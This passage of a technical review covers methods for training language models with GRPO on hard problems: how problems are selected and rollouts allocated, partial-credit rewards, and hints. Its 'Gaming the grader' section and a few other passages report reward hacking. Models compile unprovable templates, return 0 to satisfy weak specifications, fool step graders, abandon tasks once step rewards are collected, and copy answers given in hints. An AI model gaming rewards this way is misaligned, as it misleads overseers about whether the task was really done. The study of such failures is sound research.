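*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. It found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with all-wrong groups and the model's relative test score, which is its score divided by the higher of the two variants' scores at that checkpoint. A model that improves for any reason fails fewer problems, so the correlation does not show that removing all-wrong groups improves a model.

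Koyluoglu's experiments test this more directly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B attempted each of about 38,000 mathematics problems eight times, and Koyluoglu sorted the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. During training, the program keeps estimating how much the rewards in each bin vary. It draws problems mostly from the bins with the highest estimates, but sometimes from bins whose estimates are uncertain. The table compares this method with others, all run with eight problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The starting model's accuracy on held-out problems was 37.5%.

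| How problems are chosen | Held-out accuracy | Training groups all right or all wrong | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Screen before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Adaptive bins | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Each of these results is an average of two runs, and a single run varies by about 0.8 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Koyluoglu also compared adaptive bins with random selection for ten combinations of problems per step and rollouts per problem. The bins removed between 55% and 96% of the wasted groups, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy, though with only ten data points, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

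Sorting the problems took about 304,000 rollouts, 19 times as many as the training run. A developer who plans many runs on the same problems can reuse the results for all of them. For a single run, dynamic sampling needs only about 34,000 rollouts in total.

The adaptive method rarely selected the 34% of problems that the starting model had never solved. Averaged over the ten combinations, it improved single-attempt accuracy by 0.6 points over random selection, but the model solved no more held-out problems within 16 attempts. Skipping hard training problems did not hurt accuracy on hard test problems. On the hardest third of the test set, where the starting model succeeded 1.2% of the time, the adaptive method also did 0.6 points better than random selection. But these runs were so short that the average training problem came up at most 0.21 times. A model usually has to see a hard problem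 many times before learning it, so skipping such problems made little difference here.

Gu and colleagues select problems by measured progress instead of pass rate. After each update, they estimate how much the model improved on the problems it just trained on, and they train a second network to pick problems with large improvements. They report a 28.6% relative improvement on AIME 2024 over the best alternative they tried. However, their estimate multiplies changes in probability by advantages, so a group of all-wrong attempts scores zero, and the network receives no signal of progress on a problem until the model first solves it.

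### Training on the hardest problems

In *DRIVE*, Zhu and colleagues concentrate on the hard problems. They begin with a broad stage of 32 steps on about 9,000 programming problems, with eight rollouts per problem, to make the fine-tuned model's answers more varied and less repetitive. In the hard stage that follows, the model trains on the 72 hardest of the 175 problems in LiveCodeBench V6 for 64 steps, then on the 50 hardest for 32 steps and the 25 hardest for another 32. The paper gives the number of rollouts per problem in this stage as 80 in one place and 64 in others. Groups of either size are far more likely than groups of eight to include a success on a hard problem.

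Zhu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The table gives single-attempt success rates in percent:

| Training after fine-tuning | LiveCodeBench V5 | LiveCodeBench V6 | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| Broad stage only | 62.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 11.2 |
| 9,000 problems, longer responses | 68.8 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| Hard stage only | 62.6 | 69.1 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
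| Both stages | 69.7 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

The hard stage trained on problems from LiveCodeBench V6, so the last two rows' scores in that column are weak evidence of performance on new problems. Codeforces is the hardest of the tests, and only the runs with a hard stage improved on it. But it has just 33 problems, so the increase from 11.5% to 18.2% amounts to about two more problems solved.

Two further runs support the same conclusion. When Zhu and colleagues added 109 hard problems from their own collection to the hard stage, the Codeforces score rose slightly to 18.8%, and scores on the other tests also rose. With a larger internal model, the Codeforces score fell from 15.5% to 12.3% in the broad stage, then rose to 19.4% in the hard stage. However, these results come from the same 33 problems.

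It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing hard problems. Zhu and colleagues argue that easy problems dilute the training signal and can destabilize training. They point to the run on all 175 problems, in which the LeetCode score fell from 57.8% to 29.6%. But that run used the broad stage's shorter token limit, while the hard stage combined longer responses with much larger groups. A run on all 175 problems with the hard stage's settings would show how much the choice of problems contributes.

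### Dropping only the easy problems

Nguyen and colleagues propose a less drastic filter called SELF. For each problem, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and it trains on the problem only if that answer is wrong. This excludes most problems the model nearly always solves but often keeps those it solves 30% of the time. The aim is to stop easy problems from dominating the updates and interfering with harder ones. SELF also replaces the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model with one that specifically discourages forgetting solutions the model could produce before training.

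They compared SELF with GRPO on three models and four mathematics tests. With the largest number of attempts, SELF solved more problems than GRPO in all twelve comparisons, and more than the starting model in nine. On Minerva, for example, where GRPO had lowered the 7B model's success rate within 256 attempts, SELF raised it to 71.7%. With a single attempt, SELF did worse than GRPO in seven of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.2 points.

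The new penalty could explain much of this, since it is meant to preserve old solutions. The filter also doesn't help the model find a first success. Problems the model never solves always pass the filter, but their groups contain only wrong attempts, so the model still learns nothing from them.

### Giving hard problems more attempts

A developer can also keep every problem and divide the rollouts unequally. At a pass rate of 50%, it takes three rollouts on average to get at least one right and one wrong answer. At 1%, it takes 100, and reaching a 90% chance takes 229. Li and colleagues treat the division as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. They define the value of spending N rollouts on a problem as

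(1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) × p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second is a rough estimate of how much one update would raise the pass rate, and it is largest at p = 1/3. A program divides 2,048 rollouts among 256 problems to maximize the total value, using pass rates from the previous pass through the data. Some problems received as many as 93 rollouts.

The rule gives the hardest problems fewer rollouts than that figure suggests. Every problem with a known success gets at least two rollouts, but under the formula a problem with a 30% pass rate should get 18 before one with a 1% pass rate gets a third rollout. A problem with no successes in the previous pass has an estimated value of zero, so it gets only the rollouts left over from the other problems. More are left over late in training, when many problems have become easy.

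On three of four models, this method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.9 to 3.8 points on average, with the same number of rollouts. For the fourth, the paper lists a gain of 2.7 points, but its scores on the individual tests imply only about 0.6. The effect on never-solved problems was small. After 1,000 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still failed every attempt on 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, compared with 3,793 under ordinary GRPO. Some of that difference may come from making more attempts at those problems, which makes a lucky success more likely. The model had solved 577 of the 3,596 at least once during training, so those were not impossible.

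Zhang and colleagues divide the rollouts within each step, so they don't need old estimates of the pass rate. The model first attempts each problem eight times. If every attempt fails, it makes two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget, an average of 16 per problem, runs out. For the 7B model, this reduced the share of problems with no correct attempts from 24.4% to 17.8%. Average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 46.9% for GRPO, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The clearer benefit was a drop of almost half in total computation. The method generates as many rollouts as GRPO but uses fewer than five per problem to update the model.

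*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) also starts with a few rollouts per problem, then allocates more to those with low accuracy, which gives hard problems more weight in the update. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines dynamic sampling with larger advantages for hard problems and reports average accuracy about 5% above other GRPO variants on two Qwen3 models.

Moving rollouts to a hard problem doesn't necessarily produce more mixed groups. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of spending four rollouts on an easier problem and 12 on a harder one, instead of eight on each. Suppose the easier problem has a pass rate of 50% and the harder one 5%. The expected number of mixed groups is 1.33 either way, but the chance that the harder problem produces a mixed group rises from 34% to 46%. If the harder problem's pass rate is 1%,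 the unequal split lowers the expected number of mixed groups from 1.07 to 0.99.

The best allocation therefore depends heavily on what a developer wants to maximize. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) aims to fill each batch with mixed groups using as few rollouts as possible, which favours problems of medium difficulty. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) bases its allocation on the chance of at least one correct rollout. That chance soon levels off on easy problems, so extra rollouts there add little.

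### Larger groups or more visits

Results on group size seem to conflict. Larger groups made the model less likely to learn a rare skill in the puzzle world described earlier, but they usually helped in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026). With 128 problems per step and a fixed number of steps, raising the group size from 16 to 64 increased GRPO's average score over seven tests by 2.5 points for a 4B model and 3.6 points for a 14B model, but only 0.1 points for an 8B model.

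The two experiments held different things fixed. With a fixed number of visits to each problem, larger groups mean more attempts in total. With a fixed number of attempts, they mean fewer visits, and several successes may fall into the same group, where the later ones add little. The table gives the expected number of groups with at least one success, if the pass rate doesn't change:

| Group size | 1% pass rate, 100 visits | 1% pass rate, 6,400 attempts | 0.1% pass rate, 100 visits | 0.1% pass rate, 6,400 attempts |
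|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 62 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 47 | 47 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 256 | 92 | 23 | 23 | 5.6 |

For a fixed number of attempts, group size hardly changes how many groups contain a success when the pass rate is 0.1%, because two successes rarely fall into the same group. At 1%, with groups of 256, most successes fall into a group that already has one, so they don't add to that number. Counting groups this way leaves out some benefits of large groups, such as less noisy updates and the greater weight a lone success gets when advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

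In Koyluoglu's experiments with 128 rollouts per step, the split that scored higher depended on how the program chose problems. With random selection, four problems with 32 rollouts each gave 41.6% accuracy, and 32 problems with four each gave 40.9%. With adaptive bins, which already favour problems likely to give mixed groups, the first split gave 42.5% and the second 42.9%. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

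Large groups make the most sense when training is limited by the number of steps, as in the hard stage of *DRIVE*. Attempts within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run one after another. If a problem with a 1% pass rate comes up once in each of 32 steps, about 2.5 of its 32 groups would contain a success with eight attempts per group, and about 15 would with 64.

More attempts also bring diminishing returns, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts tend to be those with the lowest pass rates. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested 21 models on mathematics problems chosen to be very hard for them. On average, each additional 64 attempts solved fewer new problems as the total number of attempts grew. At a pass rate of 0.001%, the first success takes 100,000 attempts on average, regardless of how a developer divides them into groups.

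## Partial credit for incomplete solutions

More attempts help only if one of them succeeds. Partial credit gives some failed attempts higher rewards than others, so a model can learn before its first success. It suits programming because most problems come with many test cases, and a failing program usually passes some of them.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem with ten tests, and none passes them all. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing. Now let the reward be the share of tests passed, and suppose the programs pass 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 tests. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.187, which gives these advantages:

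| Tests passed | Advantage without division | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| 3 (two programs) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.10 | +0.53 |
| 5 | +0.20 | +1.07 |
| 6 | +0.30 | +1.60 |

The update makes the last three programs more likely, although none of them works. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how small an improvement is. If seven programs pass no tests and the eighth passes one, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same advantage that a single correct program among eight would get under a right-or-wrong reward.

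Partial credit also changes the update when a group contains a success. If the best program above had passed all ten tests, its advantage would be +2.26 with partial credit and +2.65 without it. The program that passed five would get +0.52 instead of −0.38. With partial credit, training maximizes the average share of tests passed rather than the chance of passing them all.

### The Manufactoria puzzles

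In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on problems that a model never solved at the start. They built DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems grouped into families, where problems in the same family need the same kind of solution. Their main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A "puller" removes a symbol from the front of the tape and chooses the robot's next stop by its colour, while a "painter" adds a symbol to the end. The game's old solutions existed only as images, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories, which no model could have seen in pretraining.

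In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular run of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had no full pass in 128 attempts per puzzle. If those attempts covered only the 100 test puzzles, they rule out an average pass rate above about 0.02%, but not a smaller nonzero rate.

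One of the model's failed programs was meant to find a blue symbol followed by three reds. It rejected the robot at the first symbol that didn't fit, so it would miss the pattern anywhere but the start of the tape. After training, the model wrote a program that went back to an earlier stage after a mismatch and kept looking. The example also suggests a weakness of partial credit here, since a program that rejects every robot should pass every test whose tape lacks the pattern.

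### A warm-up followed by the strict reward

Sun and colleagues trained a model on 48 puzzles per step, with 16 rollouts per puzzle. The model made no progress with a right-or-wrong reward alone. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.

They then used the graded reward only as a warm-up before switching to the strict reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and the trained model ended close to 100%, including on the test puzzles. On 16 H100 GPUs, 1,000 steps took about three days, so the plateau lasted more than a day.

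During that 450-step plateau, the model made about 346,000 attempts and visited each puzzle 29 times. At a pass rate of 0.01%, about 35 of those attempts would succeed. That happens to match the number of successful groups that gave even odds of learning in the puzzle world described earlier, but the actual pass rate is uncertain and presumably rose during training. Because all the puzzles need a similar method, a success on one could also help with the others.

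The warm-up may have helped by making full solutions slightly more common, or by teaching the model the new language so that later successes were easier to build on. The published settings list only one random seed, and luck matters a lot when a run depends on a few early successes. But Sun and colleagues saw a similar plateau and jump with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS. On REGEX, a related family that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could occasionally solve, 100 steps of warm-up made training faster and steadier than using the strict reward from the start. Another REGEX run collapsed when training continued long after the model had learned the task.

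Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the jump come sooner. In the first, they saved successful solutions and added as many as three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly, probably because the saved solutions came from older versions of it. In the second, they kept adding saved solutions and also showed the model which tests its program had failed, then let it continue writing. This also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable. The model often stuck to its original wrong solution even after seeing the failed tests.

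The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the factory must put given symbols at the beginning of the tape. Painters can only add to the end, so one solution is to paint a marker followed by the new symbols, then move the original symbols one by one from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. During the warm-up, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

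### Whether the jump is grokking

Sun and colleagues call the sudden improvement "grokking". The word usually describes a model that fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the delay between fitting and generalizing as the characteristic sign of grokking.

The Manufactoria runs have the long plateau and the sudden jump, but not that gap. The published curves show the pass rate on the training puzzles, so during the plateau the model was failing the problems it was practising on and had no memorized solutions to generalize from later. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same pattern more cautiously, as one that "resembles" grokking.

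The one-parameter model described earlier produces such a curve through slow growth alone. With unlimited rollouts, a pass rate that starts at 0.01% stays below 1% for about 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%. Plotting the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, with enough attempts to measure it, would show whether the Manufactoria runs were improving steadily all along.

The jump doesn't depend on partial credit either. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, using only the strict reward. The model could solve a few of these problems at the start, but its pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

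### Learning a quotation and one competition problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared strict and graded rewards on a much simpler task. The model had to produce a 14-word film quotation beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". The strict reward required the exact text. The graded reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

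reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Training with the graded reward raised the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation from 0.48% to 48.8%. The strict reward raised it to 10.0%, although Clay and colleagues describe that run as a complete failure. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, started at 0.31% and reached 7.0% with the graded reward and 0.71% with the strict one. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached 99.9% without partial credit, after a plateau of about 40 steps.

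Edit distance works here because the reward program has the exact answer and can score how close each attempt is, almost letter by letter. It also gives near misses nearly full marks. A model that added the missing apostrophe to "youre" in the target text would still score about 0.99. Clay and colleagues suggest this is why a model they had first fine-tuned on the quotation did worse with the graded reward than with the strict one.

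Their reasoning experiment used stepwise rewards on only one problem, from the AIME 2025 competition. The task is to count the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up a correct factorization, and awarded up to 0.6 in total, with later milestones worth more. The right answer earned 1. Answering 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Solutions lost points for repeating steps or leaving out the final answer.

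In 128 attempts at each stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the strict reward and 92.2% after training with the stepwise reward. The difference is far too large to be sampling error. But Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, and the stepwise reward used milestones written by people who knew the solution, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model got better at other problems.

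The strict run may also have ended too early. In the one-parameter model, a problem whose success rate has risen from 3.9% to 10.2% has been through more than half the training time it needs to reach 50%. However, Clay and colleagues describe the curve as flat at around 10%, which counts against this explanation.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never shows. Their results support this for rare behaviours but not for absent ones. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and it still never did after training with either reward. In another test, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to avoid the correct solution to the AIME problem. With stepwise rewards, its average reward then rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without giving the right answer. It never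 gave that answer, so it may have learned only to collect partial credit.

### Programs that pass most tests but lead nowhere

On ordinary programming problems, partial credit has done less well. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit with the right-or-wrong reward on three models and two training algorithms. Training used 3,521 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and ran for 768 steps. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning but hardly changed the final result. Single-attempt success on held-out problems was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without it. Success within 16 attempts was 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without it.

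Partial credit also didn't make many more training problems solvable. Both runs solved 2,650 of them and neither solved 774, so the outcome was the same for 97%. Each run solved about 50 that the other missed. A warm-up like the one in DELTA, with partial credit for the first 256 steps and the strict reward afterwards, also brought no clear benefit. It scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% within 16.

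The contrast with Manufactoria may come from how similar the problems are to one another. All the HAS puzzles need much the same method, so what the model learns from solving one can help it solve hundreds of others. In Li and colleagues' varied collection, each problem came up only about 14 times, and solving one may not help much with the next.

Li and colleagues also found that the number of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to working. They took 392 problems on which every rollout had failed but a stronger model had found a correct solution. A single small update using partial credit barely changed the probability of the correct solution on average. When they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, the update noticeably raised the correct solution's probability. The experiment tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it could miss progress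 towards others.

To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only small fixes and those that were dead ends, for example because they used the wrong algorithm or were too slow. On 318 of the 392 problems, the group contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those groups, the best dead end passed more tests than the best fixable program. One dead end multiplied all the numbers in a grid together and then divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, but on the rest the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Fixing it would require a different method, yet partial credit rewarded it more than a program with a fixable mistake.

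Another problem is that easy tests usually outnumber hard ones. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs written by Qwen3-8B for a large set of competition problems, counting a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Passing a few more easy tests can then raise a program's reward more than passing the hard one that matters.

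Their method, VeRPO, gives more weight to tests that few programs pass and less to tests that resemble many others in difficulty. It also keeps a separate reward for passing everything. They compared several rewards on Codeforces problems, allowing the model up to four tries at each problem with feedback in between:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
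| Reweighted tests | 37.6% |
| Reweighted tests and a reward for passing all | 40.4% |

VeRPO scored 34.7% without partial credit, so some of the gain comes from other changes. The advantage over the right-or-wrong reward was smaller when the model had only one try per problem, averaging 1.3 points across six benchmarks. Still, the comparison suggests partial credit can help if the reward measures progress on the difficult part of a problem. Partial credit also helped on the FlowFree puzzles described earlier, where Zhu and colleagues rewarded properties such as connected paths.

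### Gaming the grader

A model can also learn to collect partial credit without making progress on the task. In the Dafny run described earlier, a program earned 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that the model drifted towards templates that compiled even when it couldn't prove them correct. GRPO's division makes this more tempting, because a lone program that earns 0.1 in a group of zeros gets the same advantage as one that earns 1. (The model also earned full rewards by exploiting weak specifications. One required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed.)

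Many mathematics problems offer no graded signal. A numerical answer close to the right one may come from wrong reasoning, and the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Giving partial credit usually means judging the steps. Clay and colleagues could do this reliably only because they wrote milestones for one known problem.

Developers can train a model to grade steps instead, but such graders are easy to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B-parameter model on AIME problems using only scores from such graders. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the rise in scores to style.

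Phasing out partial credit can limit the damage. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained to edit videos with tools, which earned rewards for both good intermediate steps and the final result. After update 30, its reward for steps kept rising while its reward for results fell. It continued to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final edit. When the researchers reduced the weight on steps to zero between updates 20 and 30, the model did about as well on three types of task as one trained only on results, scoring 0.568 against 0.559. On a fourth type, it scored 0.141 higher than the untrained model, while the one trained only on results scored 0.050 higher.

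## Hints and partial solutions

A hint is part of a solution, or advice about one, that the model sees during training but not at test time. It makes some attempts succeed, so the model can learn from the usual right-or-wrong reward without partial credit for failed attempts. Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 0.1%, and adding the first third of a solution to the prompt raises it to 30%. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures then rises from 0.8% to 94%.

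Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how much hints help. They took 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a step-by-step solution to each. Then they put part of the solution in the prompt and measured how often Qwen3-1.7B solved a problem within eight attempts:

| Share of the solution shown | Solved within eight attempts |
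|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| 100% | 85.4% |

With a quarter of the solution in the prompt, a group of eight attempts was about 15 times as likely to contain a success. Even the full solution didn't always lead to the right answer, partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 had itself failed on 11 of the problems.

Mixed groups are not enough, because the model eventually has to solve the problem without the hint. Training on a hinted rollout makes the model more likely to solve the problem when the hint is in the prompt. This training changes the model's answers to the original problem only because the model uses the same parameters with and without the hint, and Zhu and Han point out that this side effect could help or hurt.

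### Learning the end of a solution first

Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt includes the first half as a hint, the model succeeds about once in 100 attempts. Once training has raised its success rate on the second half to 90%, its pass rate without the hint rises from 0.01% to 0.9%, and training can continue without the hint. The model then needs about 100 attempts to find each half, rather than 10,000 to find both at once.

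*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result, in which a hint reduces the number of attempts needed to roughly its square root. The proof assumes that each situation has its own parameters and that the model has a reasonable chance of writing the hint itself. If the start of a solution depends on an idea the model almost never has, learning to finish the solution won't help the model start it.

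### A fixed opening from a human solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), a method from Qu and colleagues, gives each hard problem one hint, the opening of a human-written solution. For each problem, they tried a few evenly spaced cut-off points and kept the shortest opening that let the starting model solve the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. The training set also includes each hinted problem without its hint.

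They tested POPE on the 256 hard problems and the mixtures with easy problems described earlier. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Training problems | Hints | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | No | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| 256 hard | Yes | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
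| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | No | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | Yes | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints added two percentage points to its single-attempt success rate and almost ten to its success rate within 16 attempts. More than half of the hard problems still went unsolved. The benefit was much larger when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, with hints raising the single-attempt success rate sixfold. Most of that gain came from preventing the loss that the easy problems caused without hints.

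More practice on the original hard problems can't explain this. If the training program drew prompts evenly, adding hinted versions reduced the original problems' share of the largest mixture from 20% to 17%, and halved their share in the run without easy problems. But the hinted and unhinted versions together made up 34% of the largest mixture, so the hard problems had more influence on each update. A run with a second unhinted copy of every hard problem would show how much that extra influence mattered.

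### Why the skill carries over

Qu and colleagues explain why practice with hints can help a model solve problems without them, even though the model never trains on writing the hints. In their account, a solution passes through some points from which the model can finish fairly often, but which it rarely reaches alone. The hint takes it to such a point, and training makes it better at finishing from there. An unhinted attempt then only has to reach one of these points to have a good chance of success.

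An unhinted attempt is unlikely to reproduce the wording of a human solution, but it may not need to. Reasoning models often recheck and retry earlier steps. When a model does this in a hinted rollout, it works through the opening of the solution in its own way and reaches points it could also have reached without the hint.

To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues changed the instructions to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to any of it, and to begin with the next step. After training with these instructions, the model solved more of the hard problems when it had the hint, but fewer within 32 attempts when it didn't. They also compared the two models' solutions to one problem given without its hint. The model trained with the original instructions used several ideas from the hint, while the one trained with the new instructions took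 a different route and used almost none.

The result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. When the model restates the opening and then succeeds, the update reinforces the restated steps along with the rest of the solution. Under the new instructions, the model never writes an opening, so training can't reinforce one and instead rewards the model for starting in the middle. Both explanations suggest that the model should write as much of the solution as possible in its own words during a hinted rollout. Zhu and Han prompt for this by giving the partial solution as background and asking for a complete solution from the start.

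Xia and colleagues measure how strongly a successful solution depends on the hint. They call this quantity hint reliance:

reliance = log π(solution | problem, hint) − log π(solution | problem)

Reliance is zero if the model is equally likely to write the solution with and without the hint, and large if it would hardly ever write it without the hint. Let p be the pass rate without the hint, p_h the pass rate with it, and R the average reliance of correct hinted solutions. Xia and colleagues prove that

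R = log(p_h/p) + D

where D measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes. D is never negative, so p is at least p_h × e^(−R). If a hint gives a pass rate of 50% and an average reliance of 3, for example, the pass rate without it must be at least 2.5%.

Xia and colleagues take the inequality to mean that hints with low reliance transfer better. But the inequality describes the current model and doesn't predict what an update will do. It also rules out the most desirable kind of hint for a very hard problem, one that greatly raises the pass rate with little reliance. Raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 50% requires an average reliance of at least log 500, or about 6.2, however the developer words the hint. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution. Over 1,000 tokens, 6.2 becomes only 0.006 per token, so their measure mainly penalizes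 hints that lead to solutions unlike those the model usually writes.

### Advice instead of solution steps

A hint can also describe an approach without carrying out any of the steps. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents NuRL, a method in which the model writes its own hints before training. It sees each problem with the correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge required. During training, it attempts each problem eight times without help. If all eight attempts fail, it makes eight more, seven of them with the hint. Leaving the hint out of one attempt makes it less likely that all eight succeed.

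Compared with plain GRPO, NuRL raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1.62 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.75 for a related model called OctoThinker and 0.79 for Qwen3-4B. Hints from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, increased the gain for Llama to 3.44 points. Chen and colleagues also varied when the Llama model received hints. The table gives single-attempt success rates in percent on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

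| When the model sees hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain GRPO) | 56.92 | 27.98 |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.41 | 24.84 |
| On every problem, once plain training has levelled off | 53.09 | 26.62 |
| Only after every attempt fails, from the start | 56.06 | 27.63 |
| Only after every attempt fails, once plain training has levelled off | 58.04 | 28.28 |

Only the last schedule beat plain GRPO, and on GPQA its advantage was less than one question out of 198. Giving hints on every problem made the model worse than giving none, probably because it got too little practice solving problems without them.

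Chen and colleagues also compared four kinds of hint: general advice, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of the answer, and the answer itself. The more a hint revealed, the lower the model's test scores. When the prompt contained the answer, the model learned to copy it, despite instructions to reason for itself rather than accept the answer blindly. Copying earned the full reward in training but didn't help at test time.

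They also report that NuRL helps the model solve more problems when it has many attempts. On GPQA, the Llama model answered 67.2% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts before training. This rose to 69.7% after training with hints it wrote itself and 95.2% after training with hints from o4-mini. But GPQA questions have only four answer choices. A model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one within 1,024 attempts, so the trained model may just have varied its choices more.

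Hints written before training can't address mistakes the model makes later. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints during training. When the solver, the model being trained on the problems, fails all eight attempts at a problem, the hint-writer reads the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint. The hint-writer's reward is the probability that a group of attempts would include both successes and failures, given the solver's pass rate with that hint. The reward is reduced if the correct solutions rely heavily on the hint. The solver then trains on the group of attempts from the best hint.

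On six mathematics tests, HiLL raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B to 24.6%, compared with 21.9% for plain GRPO, and that of Qwen2.5-7B to 44.2%, compared with 41.1%. Without the penalty for relying on hints, HiLL averaged 23.7% with Llama and 42.7% with Qwen, so the penalty accounts for a third to a half of the gain. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as plain GRPO for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen. Xia and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of steps, so the results don't show whether plain GRPO would have caught up given the same time.

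The penalty made hints shorter and more general. One problem was to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint-writer suggested expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and 13% of attempts succeeded. Without the penalty, it wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and the line equations, and 38% succeeded.

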